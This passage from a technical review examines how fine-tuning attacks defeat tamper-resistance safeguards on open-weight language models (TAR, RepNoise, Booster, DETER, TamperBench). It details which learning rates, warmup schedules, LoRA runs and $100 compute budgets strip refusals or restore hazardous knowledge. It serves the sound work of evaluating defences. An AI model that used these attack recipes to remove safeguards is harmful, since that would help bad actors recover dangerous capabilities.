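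$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\theta'$ is the weights after a short simulated attack. The first term keeps the model safe and useful, $R$ is high if the simulated attack succeeds, and $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts.

Booster, one of the six defences, simulates a single attack step. The harmful loss is low when the model readily produces harmful answers. If the gradient of this loss is $g$, a step of length $a$ against the gradient lowers the loss by about $a\lVert g \rVert$. Booster penalises that drop, which makes the gradient small at the weights the developer releases. An attacker who starts from those weights makes slow progress at first.

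But the slope changes as the attacker moves. After a displacement $\delta$, it is approximately

$$g(\theta + \delta) \approx g(\theta) + H\delta$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Booster makes the first term small but doesn't directly control the second, which can grow with distance. After thousands of steps, the attacker may have reached weights where the harmful loss falls steeply again.

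The developer could simulate a longer attack, but the compute required grows quickly. If every step of the defence's training included a simulated attack of 3,375 steps, 1,000 training steps would require more than three million attack steps. The attacker could still train for longer than the simulated attack.

The other defences have similar limits. Some protect the model only against weight or activation changes up to a certain size. Others train it so that learning harmful answers also damages its general ability, but further training could weaken that link.

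Such defences won't necessarily fail, since training against short attacks could happen to produce a model that resists long ones. The experiments fit the explanation, but Zloczower and colleagues didn't measure whether harmfulness rose when the weights left the protected region. Many defended models became harmful about as quickly as the undefended ones, so some of the protection may have been weak from the start.

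### Training until the model catches up

An experimenter can train until the model reaches a chosen level of performance and report how much training that took, instead of fixing the length of the attack. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) does this for models with suppressed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It measures tokens to parity, the number of fine-tuning tokens a safeguarded model needs to match a stated reference model on the suppressed ability.

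The reference was a model of the same size that had pretrained on unfiltered data. The ability was predicting text from PubMed, a database of medical research, which they measured as the loss on articles held back from training. If $h$ is the attacker's choice of learning rate and warmup, tokens to parity is

$$T = \min_h \, \min\{D : L_{\text{PubMed}}(\theta_{h,D}) \le L_{\text{PubMed}}(\theta_{\text{ref}})\}$$

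The inner minimum is the number of tokens $D$ at which one attack first reaches the reference loss. The outer minimum is the smallest such number across the attacks.

The outer minimum makes the comparison between defences fair, because different models can have different best learning rates. Among the 113-million-parameter models trained with AdamW, the best rate for attacking was $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for a model with filtered data and twice that for one with the new defence. Using the lower rate on both would have made the new defence look stronger than it was.

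Glarou and Jaggi therefore repeated the search for each model and each ordering of the fine-tuning data. For models trained with Muon, they tried rates from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$. The best rate always fell inside the range they searched, and attacks at higher or lower rates were slower or failed. They also attacked each model with the optimizer used to pretrain it, because AdamW was slower against models trained with Muon.

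Their defence, DETER, filters medical documents out of the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it uses some of the filtered documents for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The table compares DETER with three alternatives, in millions of tokens to parity. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases, and RMU tries to remove knowledge after pretraining.

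| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

DETER's advantage grows with model size, but the ratios are less precise than they look. Each step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model reached parity after about two and a half steps and the DETER model after about 51. One more step for the filtered model would have lowered the ratio from 20 to about 15.

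The absolute numbers are also small. Two million tokens is 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every method reached parity. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this, and add that they pretrained each model only once and can't tell whether the trend continues in larger models or for genuinely hazardous knowledge.

Document filtering withstood only 0.1 million tokens of training here, but 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The two experiments used different models, subjects and measurements. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and common vocabulary, without learning the facts that an exam would test.

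Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this explanation. They also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions, which is high when a model assigns the right answer a low probability. Before the attack, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss was 1.37 higher than the reference model's. By the time the filtered model matched the reference on PubMed text, the gap on medical questions was 1.54, so the attack had not narrowed it.

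DETER's lead also depends on the measure. At the two largest sizes, Glarou and Jaggi continued training well beyond parity, to 8 and 16 million tokens. By the end, DETER was no better than token filtering on medical questions, though still better than document filtering. Researchers who report tokens to parity should therefore state what the model had to match, and ideally use a test close to the harm it is meant to represent.

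### What slowing the attacker can guarantee

All these defences try to make an attacker need more steps. Rosati and colleagues asked how far that approach can go, starting from a standard result about gradient descent. Let $L$ be a bound on how sharply the loss curves. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the learning rate has to be around $1/L$. In the worst case, reaching a point where the gradient is smaller than $\epsilon$ then takes about

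$$\left(\frac{L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

steps, where $\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert$ is the distance between the starting weights and the solution. Ten times the curvature means up to a hundred times as many steps. Under more favourable assumptions and with the best method that uses only gradients, the number still grows with the square root of $L$, or about 3.2 times for the same increase.

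A developer who can raise the curvature without changing the model's answers can therefore make ordinary fine-tuning as slow as they like. Rosati and colleagues built such a defence and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. When the defence was strong enough, every run at five learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ made the model unusable within a few dozen steps. Before fine-tuning, the defended model scored within about one percentage point of the original on general benchmarks.

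This guarantee applies when people train the model in the usual way. It could stop a developer from accidentally removing safeguards, but it would also stop them from fine-tuning the model for legitimate work, because the defence slows learning on all data.

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence and can alter the model can restore fast training, using extra resources that grow only linearly with model size. In their test on a small model with the strongest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases might deter someone with few resources or little skill, but not a well-funded group.

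Under the paper's assumptions, the same limit applies to any defence that works by slowing convergence without bound. The limit doesn't rule out defences that work differently.

This defence would do very well in a test that only trained for longer. The model breaks down within a few dozen steps, so doubling the number of steps or trying another learning rate from the sweep makes no difference. The experimenter would see a flat curve and might conclude that the defence holds, even though an attacker could remove it with a few times the usual compute. Varying training length and learning rate is therefore no substitute for trying to work around the particular defence.

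### Steps, examples and tokens as units

The three main experiments span a factor of about 200 in training steps and 150 in tokens. The order of magnitude of the gap between any two of them depends on the unit used to measure it.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Zloczower and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi, largest DETER model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 3,375 | About 51 |
| Distinct examples | 80,000 | 9,000 | About 1,000 |
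| Examples processed | 160,000 | 27,000 | About 1,000 |
| Tokens | 305 million | At most 13.8 million | 2.09 million |
| Peak learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ or $2 \times 10^{-3}$ |

O'Brien and colleagues trained for about three times as many steps as Zloczower and colleagues but used at least 22 times as many tokens. The gap is probably larger, because the maximum of 13.8 million tokens for Zloczower and colleagues assumes that all 27,000 examples reached the 512-token limit.

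Training steps are the natural unit for measuring an attack on a defence that tries to keep the weights from moving far, but a step count means little without the learning rate. In Rosati and colleagues' results for RepNoise, a defence that replaces a model's internal response to harmful text with noise, the model had not recovered to 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but it took only 40 steps at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying steps by learning rate doesn't make the two runs comparable either, since the unsuccessful run has the larger product.

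The number of distinct examples matters most when the attacker has to teach the model something new. The number of passes over the data may matter more for removing refusals, where a few dozen examples can be enough.

The number of tokens is the best guide to computation, and therefore to price, as long as the paper also gives the model's size. But researchers count tokens differently. Zloczower and colleagues plot only the tokens in the harmful answers, because the model doesn't train on the requests, whereas Glarou and Jaggi count all the text. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If a paper gives steps, batch size, distinct examples, total tokens and learning rate, readers can work out whichever unit they need.

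### What a fixed-length test supports

An attacker will use whichever settings work fastest, so if a safeguard fails after 126 steps in one experiment, surviving 10,000 steps at other settings doesn't make it any more durable.

When an attack fails, it is useful to run it on an undefended model as well. If that model doesn't become harmful either, the attack was too weak to test the defence. Rosati and colleagues found that even the unfiltered version of O'Brien and colleagues' model needed a learning rate of at least $10^{-5}$ to learn effectively, so a failed attack at a lower rate would not have been evidence that filtering works.

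A fixed-length test can still work well when the attacker's training is limited. If a service allows customers at most 1,000 steps, an experimenter can run 1,000 steps at every learning rate it offers and report the worst result. Someone who holds the weights has no such limit and can do more than fine-tune. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model and also gave it a passage containing the answer, none of the defences they tested held, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

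## Safety claims tested over too narrow or too extreme a range

A defence's developers are usually the first to test it, and they also choose the attacks. If those attacks cover too few settings, the defence can look much stronger than it is. The best-documented example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

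### A claim that shrank from thousands of steps to hundreds

TAR is meant to stop people from recovering dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning a model after its release. The developer first trains the model to respond to hazardous text with internal noise, then simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks and trains the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the next token throughout them.

In their preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tried 28 attacks, with 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some cases. After these attacks, the defended Llama-3-8B model averaged 31.3% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. In the conference version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

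A software fault had made the early results look better. The simulated attacks and the test attacks both shuffled their training examples, but a Hugging Face component replaced the researchers' random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks only used orders that the defence had already trained against. After fixing this, Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order, while resistance at 500 steps was consistent for nearly all the attacks. Their revised biosecurity tests used 26 attacks of 500 steps each, and accuracy after the attacks averaged 35.2%.

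Those 26 attacks differ in dataset, optimizer, schedule and batch size, but they use only three learning rates: $2 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$. Most use one of the two higher rates, which are also the rates of the simulated attacks. Four of the 26 use SGD or Adadelta at these same low rates, which would probably make them weak against an ordinary model too.

The researchers reported some of the gaps. In the preprint, they acknowledged that TAR did not withstand the two attacks that used LoRA, and in the revised paper they also reported weaker results at some learning rates. They expected that future work could easily fix the LoRA problem, because they had already fixed a similar one. An attack that trained on two kinds of biology text in turn had raised accuracy to 58.7%. When they added a 64-step version of it to the simulated attacks, accuracy after the 500-step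 attack fell to 29.7%. This large improvement also suggests that TAR's resistance depends on training against similar attacks, and an attacker can pick a method that the developer never simulated.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether harmless fine-tuning would undo the safeguard. After they trained the defended model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, they used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the default in Hugging Face's TRL library. The result is encouraging for developers who use low learning rates, but it doesn't establish that the safeguard would survive fine-tuning at the default rate.

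### Retests that changed one detail at a time

Qi and colleagues found that a different random order could defeat RepNoise. They ran the same test on TAR, then changed other details of both evaluations. They used the models that the defences' developers had released.

| Defence | What changed | Original result | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Order of the training examples, five runs per attack | No recovery in two attacks, about 45% accuracy in a third | Best run above 60% in all three |
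| TAR | Longer warmup, then a decaying learning rate | No recovery with a 30-step warmup | Consistently recovered most of the accuracy |
| TAR | Training text that the defence was meant to leave alone | | Recovered most of the accuracy |
| TAR, first release | Chat-style prompt and free-text answers, no fine-tuning | About 25% accuracy | Above 45% |
| RepNoise | Hugging Face's standard trainer | Low harmfulness | About as harmful as the undefended model |
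| RepNoise | 100 harmless training examples | | Largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions |

A hobbyist could make most of these changes, because using the standard trainer is easier than writing a custom one and five runs still take little compute for a model of this size.

The RepNoise safeguard also failed inside the range its developers tested. They had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples at learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$, and had acknowledged that higher rates could break the safeguard. When Qi and colleagues used the same rates and data in the standard trainer, the protection disappeared. A sweep can therefore include a learning rate that breaks the safeguard and still miss the failure if its code trains the model poorly.

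The first TAR model scored at chance on the usual WMDP test, which checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its next token. Without any further training, it got over 45% right when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. TAR's developers traced this to biology text that had slipped into the data for preserving ordinary abilities, and they released a second version without the weakness. That version often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?".

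Qi and colleagues ran all of their fine-tuning attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps. Their results therefore refute the preprint's claim that TAR resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but don't directly test the later claim that it resists hundreds.

### Why a gentler attack worked better on TAR

To find out why the longer warmup helped, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient during training. When they attacked TAR without enough warmup, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights that damaged the model.

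Warmup keeps the first updates small. Over the first ten steps, the learning rates add up to ten times the peak rate without warmup, 1.8 times with a 30-step warmup and 0.55 times with a 100-step warmup. With the 100-step warmup, the spike mostly disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly to near zero.

This may also explain why LoRA defeated TAR at learning rates that would normally be too low for it, since LoRA's slow start works much like a warmup. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

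In one of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues show as evidence of TAR's strength, the training loss stays above 7 for all 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about $e^{-7}$, or 0.09%. The same attack on an older defence brought the loss down to normal levels in under 20 steps. An attacker who has fine-tuned a model before would probably soon recognise a loss of 7 as a failed run and try other settings.

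### How averages hide successful attacks

The preprint's main results average accuracy on each subject over all 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues object that this gives little weight to LoRA, the most effective attack, because only two of the 28 used it. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%. The defence would look almost completely successful, even though an attacker who tried all 28 would have a model that scores 65%.

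Adding more weak attacks would lower the average without making the model safer. Of the 28 attacks, 20 trained on the same biology dataset with different settings, so the average also depends on which variations the researchers included. In the revised evaluation, Tamirisa and colleagues also averaged each attack's results over three random seeds, which hides the best run that an attacker could keep.

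TAR's revision fits a wider pattern. In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison in *TAMPERBENCH*. A later example is Rosati and colleagues' 126-step attack on a model that had survived 10,000 steps in its developers' tests.

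The comparison describes the best defences known in 2025 under the attacks outsiders had tried by then, so it doesn't mean that several hundred steps is a safe budget to test against. It is more useful as a warning that results depend on who ran the test, because developers often report how long particular attacks ran without success, while outsiders usually look for the quickest attack that works.

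### TamperBench's wider search

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test every model and defence against the same attacks, with a real search over settings. They tested 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR and circuit breaking.

TamperBench has nine attacks. Two train on harmless text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to represent accidental damage. Another two use the same two training methods on harmful answers, and a fifth trains on harmful answers translated into French. Three more, called jailbreak-tuning, add a fixed piece of text to the harmful examples, such as a claim that the request is for education. The ninth optimises an artificial input to the model without changing the weights.

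Each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks had 40 trials. Software chose the settings for each trial based on how harmful the models from earlier trials were. The table gives the range it searched.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Anything from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant or cosine decay |
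| Prompt format | Three options |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Distinct examples | 1,350 |
| Epochs | 1 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Optimizer | AdamW |

After the 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues discarded every model whose score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they reported the model with the highest StrongREJECT score.

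At least one attack raised the score of each of the 21 models above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of them, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary full fine-tuning (0.82) and LoRA (0.81) were nearly as effective. An attacker who searches over learning rates well enough doesn't need an unusual method.

The defences gave little protection. The average score after malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.85 both without a defence and with CRL, a newer relative of circuit breaking. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it was real, since TAR's score rose only to 24% when another language model graded the answers.

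Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. Four left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers mostly used the default settings from the original papers, and at least one defence may not have been reproduced faithfully, since they found no benefit from it even when they ran its original code. These results are therefore slightly weaker evidence than the tests of models released by the defences' developers.

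### What TamperBench holds fixed

TamperBench varies the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 but fixes the dataset size at 1,350 examples for every fine-tuning attack. One pass over them at a batch size of 16 takes about 85 steps, but the search includes step limits of up to 1,024. The paper doesn't specify whether the epoch setting or the step limit ends the run. If the epoch setting does, the four largest step limits all produce the same 85-step run. If the step limit does, the longest runs make about 12 passes over the same 1,350 examples.

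A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that dataset size matters somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues increased the harmful dataset from 64 examples to 3,000, the best StrongREJECT scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7, with a similar loss of capability. Letting the search choose other optimizers made no difference, since the best attacks still used AdamW. At least in this case, more data may help an attacker more than a wider choice of optimizers.

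Forty trials is also a small number for a search this wide, since the LoRA attacks have 144 combinations of steps, schedule, prompt format and rank even before the learning rate is varied. Their highest learning rate equals Baseten's best LoRA rate, so the most harmful setting for some models could be at the edge of the range or beyond it. The researchers optimized only for a high StrongREJECT score and applied the capability constraint afterwards, so some trials could have produced models that they then discarded. An attacker who optimized for harmfulness and capability together might do better. TamperBench's scores are therefore more likely to understate what an attacker could achieve than to exaggerate it.

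The ninth attack, which optimises the input, had no hyperparameter search because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning. It appeared relatively mild on models with seven or eight billion parameters, but that result comes from a single setting.

The two attacks with harmless data have the opposite problem. Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful model from each set of 40, as they did for the malicious attacks. An ordinary developer would choose the model that performed best on the task, and would probably have a more useful task than imitating passages from books, as the models were trained to do here. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after these runs is the result an unlucky developer would get, and a typical developer would probably do less damage.

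### When the attack breaks the model

Without the capability constraint, the search often selected training settings that severely damaged the model. After full fine-tuning on harmful answers, the highest-scoring version of Qwen3-8B got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing gives about 10% because each question has ten options, so the model had lost around five-sixths of its margin over guessing. Its StrongREJECT score still made it look very harmful.

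The two results are compatible because StrongREJECT scores are higher for answers that are specific and convincing, and a model can write instructions that are both but completely wrong. Across 48 model-attack pairs, changes in MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT had a correlation of only −0.39, so neither score can be used as a substitute for the other.

A study that reported only this Qwen model's harmfulness would exaggerate the danger and point other researchers towards the wrong settings. A developer who tuned a defence against that attack would be preparing for an attacker who doesn't mind ending up with a useless model, and might leave the model open to a milder attack that keeps its knowledge intact.

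Comparisons between models can go wrong in a similar way. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8B version. The two models refused about equally often. The small one scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing, so the lower score doesn't show that it was more resistant to the attacks.

An attack that damages a model can also make its safeguard look stronger. Tamirisa and colleagues note that when TAR kept WMDP accuracy low after an attack, the model's accuracy on ordinary subjects was usually low as well. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's general ability is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if every attack has this effect, but Qi and colleagues recovered the hazardous knowledge with a gentler schedule. Some of the original attacks had therefore failed because they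 damaged the model, and an attacker could avoid that damage. A low score on hazardous questions is good evidence of protection only if the model can still answer other questions, or if the experimenter has tried hard to find settings that keep it working.

### Setting the capability constraint

TamperBench's 10% limit on capability loss is a convention. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Some attackers would accept a 20% loss. The Zephyr model with the CTRAP defence lost about 13% of its capability when Zloczower and colleagues attacked it, so a similar attack would fail under the 10% limit but succeed under the 20% limit. Researchers can avoid having to defend a single limit by reporting the most harmful model at several.

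A relative limit also fails when the defence has already ruined the model. Two of the defences that Hossain and colleagues built, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models to between 7% and 9%, which is below chance. An attacked model can then stay within the limit by not scoring much worse than chance, even if it has no useful capabilities. For such models it makes sense to add a minimum score, or to compare the attacked model with the undefended original.

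The size of the test matters too. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. For a model that gets 45% right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{560}} \approx 0.021$$

or about two percentage points, while the 10% limit allows a drop of 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the noise, but a model close to the limit could still pass or fail by luck.

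The capability test should also resemble what the attacker wants to do. In TamperBench, a large drop in MMLU-Pro scores usually came with similar drops in instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming, so MMLU-Pro is a fair measure of general ability. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills. An attacker who wants help with biology might therefore keep a model that fails the MMLU-Pro limit, or reject one that passes.

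### When a weak attacker is the right one

Some defences fail against TamperBench's full attack because their developers designed them for a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues tested this by limiting a LoRA attack to 64 steps and making only 2% of its examples harmful. At a batch size of 16, that is about 20 harmful examples in the whole run. They searched for the strongest version of this weak attack, tuned two defences against it, and then repeated the search on the tuned models.

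Tuning the defences helped in some cases. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on base Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defences also usually damaged general ability less than the default ones. Against the full-strength attack, every combination still scored at least 0.82.

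The 0.07 result is useful for a threat model in which a customer mixes a few harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary file, hoping the provider's screening will miss them. Such a file might well contain 2% harmful data. The limit of 64 steps is harder to justify, because a hosted service like OpenAI's allows thousands. To rely on this result, a provider would need to impose a similar limit or repeat the test with longer runs. It would also need to test Booster on its own model, because Booster helped much less on Llama.

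Qi and colleagues also defend claims about weaker attackers, as long as researchers specify the attacker. A safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning would protect developers who never intended to remove it, even if any determined attacker could. A paper overstates its result if it tests a weak attacker but its abstract claims protection against a strong one.

### Unrealistic settings as stress tests

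An experimenter can have good reasons to use settings that no actor would choose, such as to support a claim that a safeguard holds. If a model still works and still refuses after training on more data than any attacker could collect, the extra data makes the result stronger. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an excessive learning rate.

Another reason is to find out how a defence works. The attacks that made TAR's loss explode were poor simulations of a competent attacker, but they revealed the unstable first steps and led Qi and colleagues to the longer warmup. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks in TAR's training from 8 steps to 64 and found that longer simulations made the resistance last longer, although even 64 steps is far shorter than a realistic attack.

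Stress-test results need a prominent label, because a striking number is easy to quote without its settings. It also helps to keep them out of any average over realistic attacks. Hossain and colleagues handle this well by putting the results without a capability constraint in a separate chart, which shows each model's loss of MMLU-Pro accuracy next to its StrongREJECT score. The chart shows that the very harmful Qwen model also lost 41 percentage points of accuracy.

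## Deriving a range for three threat models

The upper and lower limits of a sweep range each need a reason. For a customer of a fine-tuning service, most of the reasons come from the provider's documentation. For an ordinary developer, they come from default settings and task scores. For an attacker who has the model weights, they start with the attacker's budget. All three ranges also depend on judgements about what people would plausibly do. If a paper labels these judgements, readers who disagree with one can work out how the range would change.

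### The service customer

Suppose a service has OpenAI's limits of 1 to 50 epochs and batches of 1 to 256 examples. A malicious customer can choose any permitted setting, so the range has to include the extremes. These are affordable. Training for 50 epochs on 5,000 examples of 200 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, which would cost $85 at Microsoft's lowest advertised price. Batch size doesn't affect the price because it changes the number of steps but not the number of tokens.

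A benign customer probably accepts the defaults or makes small changes to them. OpenAI advises adding or removing one or two epochs, so if "auto" picks three epochs, the range is one to five.

| | Malicious customer | Benign customer |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1, 3, 10, 50 | 1 to 5, if "auto" picks 3 |
| Batch size | 1, 16, 256 | "auto" |
| Learning-rate multiplier | 0.3, 1, 3, 10, then further if needed | The "auto" value, half of it and double |
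| Data | Several shares of harmful examples | Complete task datasets |
| From documentation | Both ends for epochs and batch size | The defaults and the change in epochs |
| Judgement | The points in between, the first multipliers, the harmful shares | How far customers change the multiplier |

The malicious range takes 48 jobs per dataset, which is under Microsoft's limit of 100 and leaves 52 for repeating jobs with new seeds or trying more multipliers. The benign range takes 15 jobs, few enough to repeat on several datasets. The repeats are worthwhile because dataset choice mattered more than the settings in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

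Outsiders rarely know what the provider's screening lets through, but they can test files with, for example, 0%, 2%, 10% and 100% harmful examples. The provider can then look up the result for the share its own filter would miss.

### The ordinary developer with an open model

Nobody has counted the settings that developers use, so this range relies on judgement more than the customer's does.

| Setting | Documented or measured | Range to test | Judgement |
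|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | Defaults of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, best rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in two experiments | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ | Some developers double the higher default |
| Learning rate, LoRA | Default of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ if left unset, advice of $10^{-4}$, best rates of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ | Few developers go outside published rates |
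| Epochs | Default of three | 1 to 5 | Developers adjust epochs as OpenAI advises its customers to |
| Examples | Public datasets of about 14,400 and 50,000, safety damage after only 100 | 100 to 50,000 | Private datasets are of similar size |

The developer's own task then narrows the learning rates. Let $T(\eta)$ be the task score after training at learning rate $\eta$, and $T_{\text{best}}$ the highest score in the sweep. The experimenter keeps the rates for which

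$$T(\eta) \ge T_{\text{best}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the loss of task performance that a developer would fail to notice or would accept. One way to choose $\delta$ is to train at the best rate with five random seeds and take the spread of the five scores. A developer who trains once can't distinguish a worse learning rate from an unlucky seed within that spread.

The choice of $\delta$ can decide the result. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on Dolly, standard settings scored 4.46 on MT-Bench and the best settings 4.89, a difference of 0.43. With $\delta = 0.5$, the range includes both settings, and the model trained with the standard ones answers 15.96% of harmful requests. With $\delta = 0.3$, the range includes only the best settings, and that model answers 4.62%. A paper should therefore report the result for more than one value of $\delta$.

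It also makes sense to keep the library defaults in the range even when their task score is too low, because many developers never compare settings and so would not find out that the score is too low.

Hossain and colleagues used a much wider range for harmless fine-tuning. Their full fine-tuning runs went up to a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, 50 times TRL's default. They required the model to keep its general knowledge but did not require it to do well on the training text. That range suits a study of the worst possible accident, but few developers would reach its upper end.

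### The attacker with $100

An attacker's range starts with the price of a GPU-hour. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, charged $2.98 an hour for an H100 on 23 November 2026. Its competitor Runpod lists the H100 SXM, the faster of the two versions it rents, at $4.39, or from $2.69 on its Community Cloud.

At the speed assumed earlier, $3 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, an H100 trains an eight-billion-parameter model on

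$$\frac{3 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600}{6 \times 8 \times 10^9} = 22.5 \text{ million tokens per hour}$$

Converting tokens into steps requires a batch size. The table uses 16 examples of 2,048 tokens each, the batch size and maximum length in TamperBench, which gives 32,768 tokens per step. The prices for Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure) come from Spheron, which has an interest in making its competitors look expensive.

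| H100 price per hour | GPU-hours for $100 | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 (Spheron, interruptible) | 45 | 1.02 billion | 31,200 |
| $2.98 (Spheron, on demand) | 34 | 755 million | 23,000 |
| $4.39 (Runpod, SXM) | 23 | 513 million | 15,600 |
| $6.88 (AWS, October 2026) | 15 | 327 million | 10,000 |
| $12.29 (Azure, July 2026) | 8 | 183 million | 5,600 |

Only the prices in this table are measured. The $100 budget and the training speed are judgements, and the number of steps also depends on the batch size. Zloczower and colleagues used at most 4,096 tokens per step, so the same money would buy eight times as many steps of that size. With LoRA, the same money pays for about 50% more training.

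Larger budgets buy proportionally more compute, although an organisation would pay contract prices. According to SemiAnalysis, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. A million dollars would have rented about 49 GPUs for a year at the March price, or 67 at the October price.

### One long run or forty trials

The attacker can spend the $100 on training length, on searching or on both. At $2.98 an hour, the options look like this:

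| Plan | Each trial | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | | 23,000 steps, 755 million tokens |
| 40 trials | 576 steps, 19 million tokens | |
| Half on each | 288 steps, 9.4 million tokens | 11,500 steps, 377 million tokens |

These figures leave out the cost of testing. If loading each trial's model and checking its answers takes five minutes, 40 trials use 3.3 GPU-hours, or about $10.

The best plan depends on what the safeguard protects. An attacker needs little data to remove refusals. One pass over the 9,000 examples that Zloczower and colleagues used takes at most 4.6 million tokens, so a single $100 run would repeat them more than 160 times. The model would probably lose too much general ability long before that. The attacker would do better to spend the money on trials. Even the 288-step trials are long enough for two passes, and most of Zloczower and colleagues' defended models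 became more harmful during the first pass.

To teach a model knowledge it lacks, the attacker needs to train on far more text. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, which would fit within the half-and-half plan's long run but not within any of the trials. An experiment that used only short trials would miss this attack.

Each of the attacker's plans requires a search for the learning rate. For LoRA, an experimenter could start with six rates from $10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$, each about three times the last. This range includes the best LoRA rates from earlier experiments, and all of Baseten's Llama runs failed at its highest rate. Five seeds at each rate take 30 trials, which leaves ten for extending the range or filling in gaps. For full fine-tuning, the experimenter can start with the same grid divided by ten.

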